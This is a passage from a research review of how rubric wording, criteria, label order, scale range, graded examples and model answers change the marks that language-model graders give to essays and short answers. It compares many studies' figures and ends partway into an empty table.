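Changing only the wording of a rubric can also change the marks. Pol and Xie (2025), in *The Effect of Rubric Language on Essay Scoring Accuracy in LLMs*, used ten essays from the US History exam that American high-school students take for college credit. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each essay from 0 to 6 with the official rubric, with a positively worded version and with a version that stressed deficiencies. The official wording matched the human scores most often, about 74% of the time. The positive version raised the average mark by 0.2, and the negative version put it 1.2 below the human average.

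A drop of 1.2 is a fifth of the scale, but ten essays on one exam cannot show how large the effect is elsewhere. The versions may also have differed in meaning. Pol and Xie checked them with software that scores how similar two texts are, but that score can be high even if the grader looks for reasons to give a point under one rubric and for reasons to withhold it under the other.

Larger studies with much stronger designs have tested models that score the output of other models, though the size of the effects may not carry over to student essays. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four paraphrases of each of several established scoring prompts and ran all five versions on five models, for 825 combinations of task, model and wording. Agreement, measured with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two sets of marks), was 0.89 across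 five runs of an unchanged prompt. Across the five wordings it averaged 0.40 in their table, though their text gives 0.24. Ten human annotators who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80.

However, the wording hardly affected the correlation with human scores. On the three data sets where Subasic and colleagues could check, the correlation was at most 0.02 higher with the best wording than with the original. These two findings are compatible if the marks from every wording reflect the same weak signal, plus errors specific to that wording. Averaging the marks should then cancel some of the errors. The mean of the five versions did correlate better with human scores, at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.49 for the best single wording.

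So a stable correlation does not guarantee stable marks. Kim's college and graduate-school roles produced almost the same R², but the model may still have ranked many essays differently under the two roles, and Kim does not report how well the marks from different prompts agreed. For a student near a grade boundary, the choice between two equally good prompts could decide the grade. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) treats a restructured prompt as a new measuring instrument that needs its own reliability check, which seems right given these results.

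### Labels, order and range

Even the numbers attached to a rubric's levels affect the marks. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, reversed the numbers, so that 1 meant excellent and 5 meant poor, and then converted the marks back. A model that relied only on the descriptions would give the same judgments as before. Since models do not always repeat their marks, the researchers compared the reversal with a second run of the normal prompt. When GPT-4o mini scored summaries, 90% of its marks were the same on a rerun but only 65% after the reversal. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 86% and 82%. Across seven models and five sets of tasks, the reversal changed more marks than a rerun did in 34 of 35 cases, though sometimes only slightly.

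The order in which a prompt lists the levels also affects the marks. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, rotated the five levels so that each appeared equally often in each position. A model with no position bias would pick each position 20% of the time. On summaries, Gemma-3-27B picked the last position 31% of the time and the first 12%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first and GPT-OSS-120B was nearly even. When one prompt covered several criteria, their order also shifted the marks. Averaging ten marks from rotated orders, instead of ten from one fixed order, raised the correlation with human scores by up to 0.08, mostly for the models with a strong position bias.

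These effects are usually modest. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the order and labels of a rubric somewhat affected how models distributed their scores, but fundamentally altered the distribution for only one small model.

In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), twelve people and six models scored the same 150 items from 0 to 5, from 0 to 10 and from 0 to 100. Agreement between the people and the models, measured by the ICC, was highest on the 0–5 scale and lowest on 0–10. This may not contradict Kim's preference for wider scales, because the ICC falls when one group marks consistently higher than the other and R² does not. In Kim's data, the ten-point scale had the best R² of the three and the worst RMSE, although her conversion method accounts for some of that. Neither study establishes which scale is best for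 essays.

### Repeated runs of the same prompt

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and a setting called temperature controls how randomly it chooses among them. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most probable option. Its marks can still vary, because tiny rounding differences in the computation can change which of two nearly tied options ranks first. In the label-reversal study, two runs of an identical prompt at temperature 0 gave the same mark for 64% to 98% of items, depending on the model and the task. Raising the temperature can affect marks as much as rewording the prompt. Subasic and colleagues found that agreement between identical runs, measured by kappa, fell from 0.89 near temperature 0 to 0.39 at 0.7.

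It is tempting to take a grader that always repeats its marks for a reliable one. To see why that is a mistake, suppose that the machine's mark for paper $i$ on run $r$ is

$$m_{ir} = h_i + b + d_i + e_{ir}$$

where $h_i$ is the human mark, $b$ is the bias, $d_i$ is an error that the machine makes on this paper every time, and $e_{ir}$ is the variation from run to run. If the errors are independent and average out to zero over the papers, the expected squared error after averaging $k$ runs is

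$$b^2 + \sigma_d^2 + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{k}$$

Repeating the prompt reveals and reduces only the last term, run-to-run variation. A machine that gives every essay a 5 has no such variation, so all of its error is in the other terms.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) reports that two small models gave repeatable scores that agreed poorly with human ratings. LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 machine-written answers three times on a scale of 0 to 100. LLaMA gave identical scores on all three runs for 97% of the answers and Qwen for 92%, but their correlations with the average of nine human raters were only 0.28 and 0.34. Disagreement among the humans cannot explain this, since any two of them correlated at 0.97 on average. LLaMA, the more repeatable model, was also the less accurate. Its scores varied between runs by about 0.3 points, while its average error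 was 27.7 points, so averaging more runs would barely have reduced the error.

Repeat runs are still worth doing because they can expose a bad grader. If two runs of the same prompt correlate at only 0.5, a single run cannot be expected to correlate with the human marks at more than about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

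## What happens to the marks when grading criteria are added?

In Lundgren's sixty essays, full criteria brought GPT-4's mean mark close to the human mean but did not improve its agreement with the teachers on individual essays. Results from experiments with thousands of papers are mostly similar. Criteria often change how harsh the marks are, which can move them closer to the human marks or further away, but they usually have much less effect on how well the model ranks the papers.

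Criteria could affect a mark in at least three ways, and each would show up differently in the data:

- They could tell the model what counts. A model that had been rewarding fluent prose would start to reward good evidence, and its correlation with the human marks would rise.
- They could fix where each mark begins. The mean and the spread would move towards the human figures, even if the order of the papers stayed the same.
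- They could add competing demands. A paper would have more ways to fall short, so the marks would drop, and the problem should shrink if the model considered one criterion at a time.

### Telling the model what counts

*Evaluating the Evaluator* (Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models' marking improves as their instructions become more detailed. It used eight collections of mostly machine-written stories, summaries, dialogues and solutions to problems, which people had rated on criteria such as coherence and surprise. One prompt asked only for a quality mark from 1 to 5. Another added the criterion's name, and the longest also defined the criterion and described what each score required.

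GPT-4 Turbo's correlation with the human ratings was 0.414 with the generic prompt, 0.468 when the prompt named the quality being rated, and 0.469 with the full rubric. Across the six models tested with all three prompts, the average correlations were 0.30, 0.34 and 0.36, so naming the quality produced about two thirds of the gain. This makes sense because the people had rated one specific quality, which the generic prompt left out.

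The descriptions helped most with unusual criteria and demanding tasks. On one collection of stories, the average correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.27 with the criterion's name and to 0.34 with the full rubric. On step-by-step solutions to reasoning problems, it rose from 0.29 to 0.35 with the name and to 0.39 with the full rubric. On dialogues, the full rubric was no better than the name alone, and one model, Phi-3 Medium, did worse with it.

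Criteria can also matter a lot when an answer has to contain particular facts. In *Grade Like a Human*, Xie, Niu and colleagues (2024) had an OpenAI model mark 40 student answers to each of six questions from an operating-systems course in Hong Kong. The model always received the standard answer. Adding the teaching staff's detailed criteria lowered the MAE on four questions, left it unchanged on one and raised it on one. The correlation with the human marks rose on five of the six. On the first question, the MAE fell from 6.97 points to 4.51 and the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.74.

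The same researchers got the opposite result on six questions from the Mohler dataset, an older collection of short computer-science answers. The detailed criteria raised the MAE on five questions, and on one of them the correlation fell from 0.69 to 0.03. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty. They argue that the model needs guidance on the operating-systems questions, which are long and often involve running code, but can judge the simpler Mohler questions from its own knowledge, so detailed criteria only constrain it there.

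That may be part of the explanation, but the criteria also came from different places. The human markers had followed the operating-systems criteria. The Mohler dataset contains no criteria, so a language model wrote them, and the people who marked those answers never used them. A model that follows such criteria could easily move away from the human marks. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from difficulty, and 40 answers per question is a small sample.

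### Five models and three sets of essays

The largest direct comparison comes from Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*. They gave five open-weight models a short prompt and a prompt with the full criteria, at temperature 0 and without graded examples. The essays came from three public datasets:

- ASAP 2.0 has 24,728 persuasive essays by American pupils, each with one overall mark from 1 to 6.
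- ELLIPSE has 6,482 essays by learners of English, with marks from 1 to 5 for each of six traits.
- DREsS has 8,487 essays, some from university classes in English as a foreign language and the rest from older collections, with marks from 1 to 5 for content, organization and language.

| Essays | Model | QWK, short prompt | QWK, full criteria | Bias, short prompt | Bias, full criteria |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
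| ASAP 2.0 | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.533 | 0.601 | −0.39 | −0.05 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.496 | 0.592 | −0.62 | −0.34 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.373 | 0.463 | −0.66 | −0.44 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.117 | 0.299 | −1.47 | −0.68 |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.137 | 0.261 | −1.45 | −1.11 |
| ELLIPSE | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.321 | 0.235 | −0.66 | −0.83 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.201 | 0.214 | −1.06 | −1.04 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.184 | 0.173 | −1.04 | −1.16 |
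| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.070 | 0.100 | −1.57 | −1.49 |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.078 | 0.078 | −1.39 | −1.27 |
| DREsS | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.414 | 0.394 | −0.19 | −0.34 |
| | Llama 3.1 405B | 0.371 | 0.342 | −0.39 | −0.60 |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.267 | 0.216 | −0.64 | −0.85 |
| | GPT-OSS 120B | 0.091 | 0.074 | −1.33 | −1.49 |
| | GPT-OSS 20B | 0.123 | 0.100 | −1.11 | −1.29 |

On ASAP 2.0, adding the full criteria raised QWK and reduced harshness for all five models. Llama 3.1 70B, the best of them, went from a QWK of 0.533 to 0.601, and its bias nearly disappeared. On DREsS, the full criteria lowered QWK slightly and increased harshness for all five.

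On ELLIPSE, the best model, Llama 3.1 70B, fell from 0.321 to 0.235, but of the other four models, two improved slightly, one stayed the same and one lost about 0.01. Kucia and colleagues conclude that short prompts generally work better when a model has to mark several traits, but on ELLIPSE the evidence for this comes almost entirely from Llama 3.1 70B.

The short prompt also differed between datasets. It named the traits on ELLIPSE and DREsS, but on ASAP 2.0 it named no criteria and only asked for an overall mark from 1 to 6. Adding criteria therefore meant describing traits the prompt already named on ELLIPSE and DREsS, but introducing criteria for the first time on ASAP 2.0. The writers and rubrics differed too, so the number of marks requested isn't the only possible reason for the different results.

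### The level moves more than the order

QWK falls both when a model ranks papers badly and when it is merely too harsh. For Llama 3.1 70B, Kucia and colleagues report enough detail to tell these apart. Rearranging the QWK formula used for Lundgren's essays gives Pearson's correlation from the bias and the two spreads:

$$r = \text{QWK} \times \frac{b^2 + s_h^2 + s_m^2}{2\,s_h s_m}$$

The last column below shows the results of this formula. They are approximate because the published figures are averages over two parts of each dataset. In each cell with an arrow, the first figure is for the short prompt and the second is for the full criteria.

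| Mark | Human spread | Machine spread | QWK | Bias | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASAP 2.0: overall | 1.01 | 0.72 → 0.91 | 0.533 → 0.601 | −0.39 → −0.05 | 0.62 → 0.61 |
| ELLIPSE: cohesion | 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.566 → 0.412 | −0.12 → −0.55 | 0.58 → 0.59 |
| ELLIPSE: syntax | 0.66 | 0.56 → 0.50 | 0.414 → 0.265 | −0.48 → −0.73 | 0.55 → 0.49 |
| ELLIPSE: vocabulary | 0.58 | 0.47 → 0.41 | 0.278 → 0.236 | −0.55 → −0.67 | 0.44 → 0.47 |
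| ELLIPSE: phraseology | 0.66 | 0.49 → 0.39 | 0.247 → 0.132 | −0.74 → −1.07 | 0.47 → 0.44 |
| ELLIPSE: conventions | 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.48 | 0.219 → 0.200 | −1.05 → −1.03 | 0.52 → 0.54 |
| ELLIPSE: grammar | 0.69 | 0.54 → 0.37 | 0.203 → 0.163 | −1.04 → −0.95 | 0.50 → 0.48 |
| DREsS: language | 0.79 | 0.72 → 0.72 | 0.458 → 0.414 | −0.50 → −0.62 | 0.56 → 0.56 |
| DREsS: organization | 0.93 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.393 → 0.362 | −0.24 → −0.40 | 0.42 → 0.41 |
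| DREsS: content | 0.99 | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.391 → 0.407 | +0.18 → +0.02 | 0.42 → 0.43 |

The correlations barely changed. The largest change was a drop of 0.06 for syntax, and the average over the six ELLIPSE traits was 0.51 with trait names only and 0.50 with full criteria. On ASAP 2.0, all of the gain in QWK came from a better average level and a wider spread of marks. On ELLIPSE, most of the loss came from harsher or more compressed marks. QWK fell most for cohesion, but adding 0.55 to each cohesion mark given under the full criteria would raise it to about 0.58, slightly above the figure for the short prompt.

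For this model, the full criteria mostly moved the boundaries between marks, and sometimes made them worse. There is little sign that the model learned what the human markers valued. This is consistent with research cited in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critical review of language models as judges. In that research, models often applied their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and blurred distinct criteria such as fluency and relevance.

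On ASAP 2.0, exact agreement rose from 17.4% to 47.1%, a much bigger improvement than the one in QWK, but the 17.4% is inconsistent with the reported MAE of 0.73 if Llama and the human graders gave only whole marks. In that case, the 82.6% of marks that didn't match would each be off by at least one, so the MAE would be at least 0.83. Either Llama gave some fractional marks under the short prompt, although the prompt asked for whole ones, or one of the figures is wrong. If Llama gave fractions, part of the gain in exact agreement may just reflect a switch to whole marks.

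### Why would criteria make a model harsher?

Kucia and colleagues suggest "contextual interference" as an explanation. In their account, long descriptions of several traits impose many constraints at once, which makes the trait marks less consistent and pushes the model towards overly strict rules of thumb. They did not test this, and their results fit it only partly. Interference should change how the essays are ranked, but the correlations hardly changed. It should also do more damage with six traits than with three, but QWK fell for all five models on DREsS, which has three traits, and for only two on ELLIPSE, which has six.

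*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test by comparing one request that covers all the criteria with a separate request for each, using GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on three school essay tasks. It measures agreement with human graders using Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order each pair of papers and runs from −1 to 1. For Llama, separate requests gave a higher tau on 12 of 13 trait marks, by about 0.03 on average. For GPT-4o, the average difference was close to zero, with separate requests doing significantly better on six marks and significantly worse on four.

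Llama therefore seems to rank essays slightly less accurately when it faces competing demands. Uniform harshness does not affect tau, though, so the experiment cannot show whether separate requests would have made the marks less harsh. Repeating Kucia and colleagues' experiment with the full description of one trait in each request, and comparing the bias, would settle this.

Huynh and colleagues found a much larger effect in a different task, where the models had to answer a list of yes-or-no questions about whether a machine-written response had followed its instructions. GPT-4o's tau was 0.167 when it answered all the questions together and 0.464 when it answered them separately, and Llama's figures were almost the same. Answering the questions together made the models too ready to say yes, so competing demands can evidently make a grader more lenient as well as harsher.

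Another explanation is how models treat partly met requirements. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared three model judges with experts on 100 samples and found the models stricter about whether a response satisfied a rubric item, probably because they treated partly met requirements differently. Full grading criteria contain many requirements that can be partly met. Suppose the description of a 4 lists five things, and a typical essay has a 90% chance of achieving each, independently of the others. A grader who insists on all five will give the 4 only 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), while one who looks for the best overall fit will give it much more often.

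This explains how longer descriptions could lower marks, but on ASAP 2.0 they raised them. The reason may be the wording at the bottom of that scale, where the lowest mark is for essays with "severe flaws" and "pervasive errors". A model that had been giving low marks freely would give fewer of them if it followed that description. If this is right, the effect of criteria depends on how strictly the model would have marked without them, much as the effect of a strict or lenient role does.

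*Prompt Design for LLM Essay Scoring* (Sanghi, 2026), published in a journal for high-school researchers, provides some secondary support. Two models labelled 5,099 segments of school essays as ineffective, adequate or effective. Without criteria, DeepSeek-R1 was too harsh and Qwen2.5-7B too generous. Adding the full criteria moved both towards the human level, but exact agreement fell from 37.6% to 29.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and rose from 43.5% to 52.2% for Qwen. QWK stayed between 0.15 and 0.18 for both.

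Sanghi then added a prompt with the base rates in words (most segments are adequate) and extra rules for particular kinds of segment. Exact agreement rose to 57.6% and 68.2%, but QWK again hardly changed, and labelling every segment "adequate" would have given 79% exact agreement.

None of this explains why Llama 3.1 70B was a full mark too harsh on grammar and conventions even when the prompt only named them. Kucia and colleagues think that human raters forgive errors when the message is clear. They also note that they did not tell the models the writers were learning English, so the models may have applied native-speaker standards. This is plausible, because Kim's elementary-school role made the marks much less harsh.

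### How detailed should the criteria be?

Short criteria may be enough. In *Do We Need a Detailed Rubric for Automated Essay Scoring*, Yoshida (2025) had four models mark 12,100 TOEFL essays with no rubric, with a 78-word rubric of one line per mark, and with the original 375-word rubric. Three of the models agreed better with the experts when they had a rubric, but the long version raised agreement (QWK) by less than 0.01 over the short one. The fourth, Gemini 1.5 Flash, did worse as the rubric got longer. Even with a rubric, QWK was only around 0.6, so rubric length mattered far less than the remaining disagreement with the experts.

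Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, asked whether reworking a rubric improves on using it as it stands. Their "single rubric" method puts the instructions, the task and the original criteria into one prompt. They compared it with four more elaborate methods:

- **Rewritten:** a model turns the rubric into a more detailed one, with explicit rules and examples.
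- **Decomposed:** a model splits the rubric into sub-criteria, and software chooses their weights using synthetic graded examples.
- **Optimised:** software searches for the prompt that performs best on synthetic examples.
- **Item by item:** the grader checks each required element in a separate request and adds up the results.

The tests included 235 school essays, 48 machine-written answers to biology questions, and HarmBench, a collection of human-labelled AI responses to harmful requests. They also included a small set of logs in which AI agents tried to order DNA through a supplier's software. The table gives the MAE as a share of the scale, averaged over five models.

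| Method | Essays | Biology answers | HarmBench | DNA-ordering logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single rubric | 0.129 | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.058 |
| Rewritten | 0.135 | 0.182 | 0.454 | 0.117 |
| Decomposed | 0.156 | – | 0.257 | – |
| Optimised | 0.258 | 0.215 | 0.205 | 0.190 |
| Item by item | – | 0.146 | – | 0.092 |

The original rubric did best on three of the four sets. Rewriting the rubric made almost no difference on essays but nearly quadrupled the error on HarmBench. Four of the five models had errors between 0.436 and 0.437 on HarmBench, which suggests that the rewritten rubric led them to give nearly every response the same mark. Checking items separately worked better on the biology answers, mainly because it helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and the smaller models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly better with the single rubric.

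RAND's experiment provides no estimate of what adding a rubric does, because every condition included one. The report says that the single-rubric method reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points, but the comparison was with other models given the same rubric. These were GPT-4.1 nano for the DNA-ordering logs and Prometheus, an older model trained specially for grading, for HarmBench. Dev and colleagues attribute the advantage over Prometheus mainly to Prometheus's weaker base model.

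Breaking up the task can still improve agreement with human graders, despite the poor result for decomposition. *AutoSCORE* (Wang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) first had a model extract the parts of an answer that the rubric mentions, such as a valid conclusion or a suggested improvement to an experiment. It then sent this list, the full answer and the official rubric in a second request for the mark. Compared with a single request using the same rubric, this raised QWK in nine of twelve combinations of model and task, across 6,656 student responses. On essays with a five-part rubric, QWK rose from 0.428 to 0.575 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.251 to 0.344 for GPT-4o. On a biology question where the marker mostly counts correct points, both Llama models did worse.

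RAND's decomposition replaced the rubric with new sub-criteria and fitted their weights to synthetic examples, while *AutoSCORE* kept the original rubric and added a step for finding evidence. This difference may explain the different results, though no experiment has compared the two methods on the same papers.

Agreement between models is a poor basis for choosing among such rubrics. In *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026), which covered 105,600 evaluations by three leading models, sharing only the structure of a rubric restored 62% of the judges' total agreement. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using human labels brought model judges closer to one another but no closer to people. If two models give the same mark after a department rewrites its criteria, they may both be misreading the new wording in the same way.

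The table below collects the changes in the marks. A dash means that there is no comparable figure for the mean.

| Study | Change to the prompt | Sample | Change in mean mark | Change in agreement with humans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kucia and colleagues, ASAP 2.0 | Full criteria added to a bare request | 24,728 essays, five models | 0.22 to 0.79 higher | QWK 0.07 to 0.18 higher |
| Kucia and colleagues, ELLIPSE | Descriptions added to six trait names | 6,482 essays, five models | From 0.17 lower to 0.12 higher | QWK from 0.09 lower to 0.03 higher |
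| Kucia and colleagues, DREsS | Descriptions added to three trait names | 8,487 essays, five models | 0.15 to 0.21 lower | QWK 0.02 to 0.05 lower |
| Murugadoss and colleagues | Criterion name, then full rubric | Eight collections of texts, six models | – | Average correlation 0.30, then 0.34, then 0.36 |
| Xie and colleagues, operating systems | Staff's criteria added to the standard answer | Six questions, 40 answers each | – | Correlation higher on five of six questions |
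| Xie and colleagues, Mohler | Model-written criteria in place of the standard answer alone | Six questions | – | Correlation lower on five of six questions |
| Yoshida | Short rubric, then long rubric | 12,100 essays, four models | – | QWK higher with a rubric for three models; long version adds under 0.01 |
| Huynh and colleagues | One request per criterion | Three essay tasks, two models | – | Average tau 0.03 higher for Llama, unchanged for GPT-4o |
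| Dev and colleagues | Rewritten rubric in place of the original | 235 essays, five models | – | Average error 0.129, then 0.135 |
| *AutoSCORE* | Extraction of evidence before marking | 6,656 responses, three models | – | QWK higher in nine of twelve combinations |
| Sanghi | Full criteria added to label names | 5,099 essay segments, two models | DeepSeek-R1 0.09 higher, Qwen2.5-7B 0.17 lower | QWK 0.01 lower for DeepSeek-R1, 0.03 higher for Qwen2.5-7B |

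## What happens to the marks when reference papers or model answers are added?

Grading criteria mostly change how harshly a model marks and have much less effect on how it ranks the papers. Graded examples and model answers might affect the ranking more, because they add facts that a description of standards leaves out.

Suppose an exam question asks, for two marks, why ice floats. The model answer says that ice is less dense than liquid water because its molecules form an open lattice. A student writes only "ice is less dense than water". A language model can compare the two answers and find that the lattice is missing, even if it could not have answered the question itself. The comparison doesn't show how many marks the student should lose for the omission. A graded example can show this if it includes a similar answer that the teacher gave one mark. But the example doesn't say why the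 teacher gave that mark, so the language model has to guess whether that student lost a mark over the lattice or something else.

Both kinds of material can also mislead the model. An example may pull other marks towards its own (psychologists call this anchoring), so a prompt with a single example marked 4 could produce too many 4s. Examples from only part of the scale give no evidence about the rest. Lundgren's two reference papers were marked 4 and 7, so GPT-4 had no example of a 2. A model may also give an essay the same mark as an example merely because they share a topic or style. A model answer can be wrong, and even with a correct one, a student may gain credit for repeating key phrases without understanding them, or lose it for reaching the right conclusion by another route.

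Reference papers and model answers overlap in practice. Many prompts label the model answer with full marks, so it also serves as an example from the top of the scale.

### Criteria, examples, or both

Poličar, Špendl and colleagues (2025), in *Automated assignment grading with large language models*, compared criteria with graded examples in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. Teaching assistants had marked 670 written answers to 36 questions. Each question had one to four criteria, 61 in all, each describing a point the answer had to contain. Six models (GPT-4o, four versions of Llama 3 and a Llama-based model from Nvidia) then judged whether each answer met each criterion.

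The full prompt contained the question, a sample correct answer, the criteria and up to ten graded answers to the same question. The models marked more strictly than the assistants when the researchers removed the graded answers, and more leniently when they removed the criteria instead. With the full prompt, the models' marks fell in between and came closest to the assistants' marks.

Poličar and colleagues show the size of these shifts only in a chart, but their accuracy figures set a limit on it. A wrong decision either credits a criterion that the assistants did not credit or refuses one that they did. If $f_+$ and $f_-$ are the shares of decisions that go wrong in these two ways, then

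$$\text{bias} = f_+ - f_- \qquad \text{accuracy} = 1 - (f_+ + f_-)$$

so the bias can never be larger than the error rate. With the full prompt, five of the models were right on 85% to 90% of decisions, and the smallest, Llama 8B, on 75%. Accuracy was similar without the criteria or without the examples, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. For the five better models, the average bias in either direction was therefore at most about 10 to 15 percentage points per criterion.

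The models were about as accurate with either prompt, but they made opposite mistakes. With criteria alone, they refused credit too often, which fits the idea that models are strict about partly met requirements. Poličar and colleagues warn that models can be "unpredictably pedantic" about how a criterion is worded. With examples alone, the models were too lenient, which is harder to explain. Students averaged at least 0.81 out of 1 on 32 of the 36 questions, so the examples may have included many successful answers, although the researchers sampled them across different combinations of satisfied criteria to keep them varied.

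Every prompt in the experiment included criteria, examples or both, so "stricter" and "more lenient" compare the model's marks with the assistants' marks, not with those it would give without either. Adding examples to a prompt with criteria raised the marks, and adding criteria to a prompt with examples lowered them.

Examples alone worked well enough on simple questions, where a new answer usually resembles one that the assistants have already marked. They worked much worse on hard and open-ended questions, for which Poličar and colleagues consider criteria essential, but only six of the 36 questions were of these two types. The examples also came from the same pool as the test answers, which held about 19 answers per question. Unless the researchers left each answer out of its own prompt, many prompts could have included the assistants' mark for the answer being graded, which would make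 examples seem more useful than they are.

### Five examples, random or similar

A larger experiment found that examples can improve the ranking of answers as well as the level of the marks. *Language Models are Few-Shot Graders* (Zhao, Silva and Poulsen, 2025) used three public collections of short answers. The Texas collection has about 2,500 answers to questions on data structures, SAF has about 4,500 on communication networks, and SciEntsBank has more than 10,000 on school science. The models marked each answer from 0 to 100, with no criteria or model answer in the prompt.

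The researchers compared three versions of the prompt: one with no examples, one with five randomly chosen graded answers to the same question, and one with the five graded answers most similar to the answer being marked. Software found the similar answers by converting each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and picking the answers whose embeddings were nearest to that of the answer being marked. Each cell below gives the results for no examples, random examples and similar examples, in that order.

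| Answers | Model | Pearson correlation | RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Texas | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.56 → 0.74 → 0.80 | 23.3 → 17.8 → 14.8 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.64 → 0.80 → 0.88 | 20.6 → 14.9 → 11.7 |
| | o1-preview | 0.55 → 0.77 → 0.82 | 21.0 → 15.3 → 13.3 |
| SAF | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.47 → 0.63 → 0.68 | 27.5 → 24.1 → 22.9 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.51 → 0.72 → 0.80 | 26.8 → 21.3 → 18.6 |
| | o1-preview | 0.72 → 0.81 → 0.78 | 20.6 → 16.6 → 17.5 |
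| SciEntsBank | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.55 → 0.67 → 0.71 | 33.6 → 30.9 → 28.5 |
| | GPT-4o | 0.60 → 0.70 → 0.77 | 31.8 → 28.0 → 25.2 |
| | o1-preview | 0.67 → 0.72 → 0.81 | 29.5 → 28.4 → 23.8 |

Random examples raised the correlation and lowered the RMSE in all nine cases, and similar examples did better still in eight. The exception was o1-preview on SAF. The researchers tested that model on only 200 answers per collection because it cost about ten times as much to run. Averaged over the three collections, GPT-4o's correlation rose from 0.58 without examples to 0.74 with random ones and 0.82 with similar ones, so the examples did more than make the model harsher or more lenient.

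It is less clear what the models learned from the examples. When the prompt has no model answer, a graded answer with full marks could also show them the correct answer, and Zhao and colleagues point out that such examples can substitute for a written solution. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the correct answer rather than how graders award marks. Adding the same examples to a prompt that already contains a model answer would separate the two effects.

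Similar examples have another advantage with short answers, because many students write nearly the same thing. If the closest example is almost identical to the new answer, the model only has to copy that example's human mark. The average of the five retrieved marks, calculated without a language model, would be a useful baseline. Long essays are seldom this similar, which may be one reason examples have helped less with them. Lundgren's two reference papers produced no clear improvement, and the seven graded examples in the Harvard prompts raised R² in one version of the experiment and lowered it in another.

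The method also needs more grading than five examples per prompt suggests. The software chose the five most similar answers from all the other graded answers to the question, roughly 30 per question in the Texas collection and 200 in SAF. A teacher who has graded only five answers has no larger set to choose from.

Zhao and colleagues also tested adding criteria to examples, using more than 3,000 proofs by mathematical induction and a seven-item rubric. GPT-4o received five similar examples both with and without the rubric. The rubric made its marks significantly more accurate on two of the four questions and made no clear difference on the other two. However, in the rubric version, each example also came with the rubric items it satisfied, so the examples themselves contained more information.

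### Right and wrong model answers

Early work on model answers mainly measured the effect of adding grading criteria to a prompt that already had a model answer. In *Large Language Models As MOOCs Graders*, Golchin, Garuda and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 grade assignments from ten students in each of three online astronomy courses. Every prompt contained the instructor's answer, labelled with full marks. Some prompts also included the instructor's criteria, and others included criteria that GPT-4 had written.

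Adding the instructor's criteria lowered GPT-4's average mark on all twelve questions, which were worth 4 to 10 marks each, by 0.15 to 0.60. The typical distance between GPT-4's average for a question and the instructor's shrank from 0.60 to 0.43 with the instructor's criteria and to 0.44 with GPT-4's own. For GPT-3.5, the distance grew from 0.63 to 0.87 with the instructor's criteria and to 0.74 with GPT-4's, so these averages do not support Golchin and colleagues' conclusion that criteria improved the alignment of both models. Each average covers only ten students. Every prompt included a model answer, so the study cannot show what the model answer contributed.

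*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) compared marking with and without a model answer. Experts judged 1,200 machine-written answers to 200 questions, most of them on business and finance and the rest on mathematics and reasoning. Five language models then classified the same answers as correct or incorrect. The experts had also judged the models' own attempts at the questions, so the researchers could separate the questions each model could answer from those it could not. The table gives Cohen's kappa with the experts, first without a model answer and then with one written by a person.

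| Model | Questions it answered correctly | Questions it answered incorrectly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.16 → 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 → 0.73 | 0.13 → 0.69 |
| Phi-4 | 0.48 → 0.67 | 0.03 → 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.08 → 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.65 |

On questions that a language model could not answer itself, its judgments were little better than chance without a model answer, and adding one made a very large difference. The difference was modest on questions it could already answer. The two columns are not directly comparable, because kappa also depends on how many of the answers were correct. The experts had the same human-written solutions when they judged, which may have raised the agreement a little.

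These results fit Xie and colleagues' view that detailed guidance helps mainly where a model lacks the knowledge to judge an answer. A model cannot fill that gap by writing its own answer to grade against. When GPT-4o graded against its own answers on questions it had got wrong, kappa was 0.13, no better than with no model answer. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) similarly reports that a judge that first answers the question and uses its answer as the reference does better where that answer is right and worse where it is wrong.

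Krumdick and colleagues also tested model answers that people had deliberately edited to reach a wrong conclusion while keeping the same style. The five models' kappa on the questions GPT-4o could answer was as follows.

| Model answer in the prompt | Cohen's kappa |
| --- | --- |
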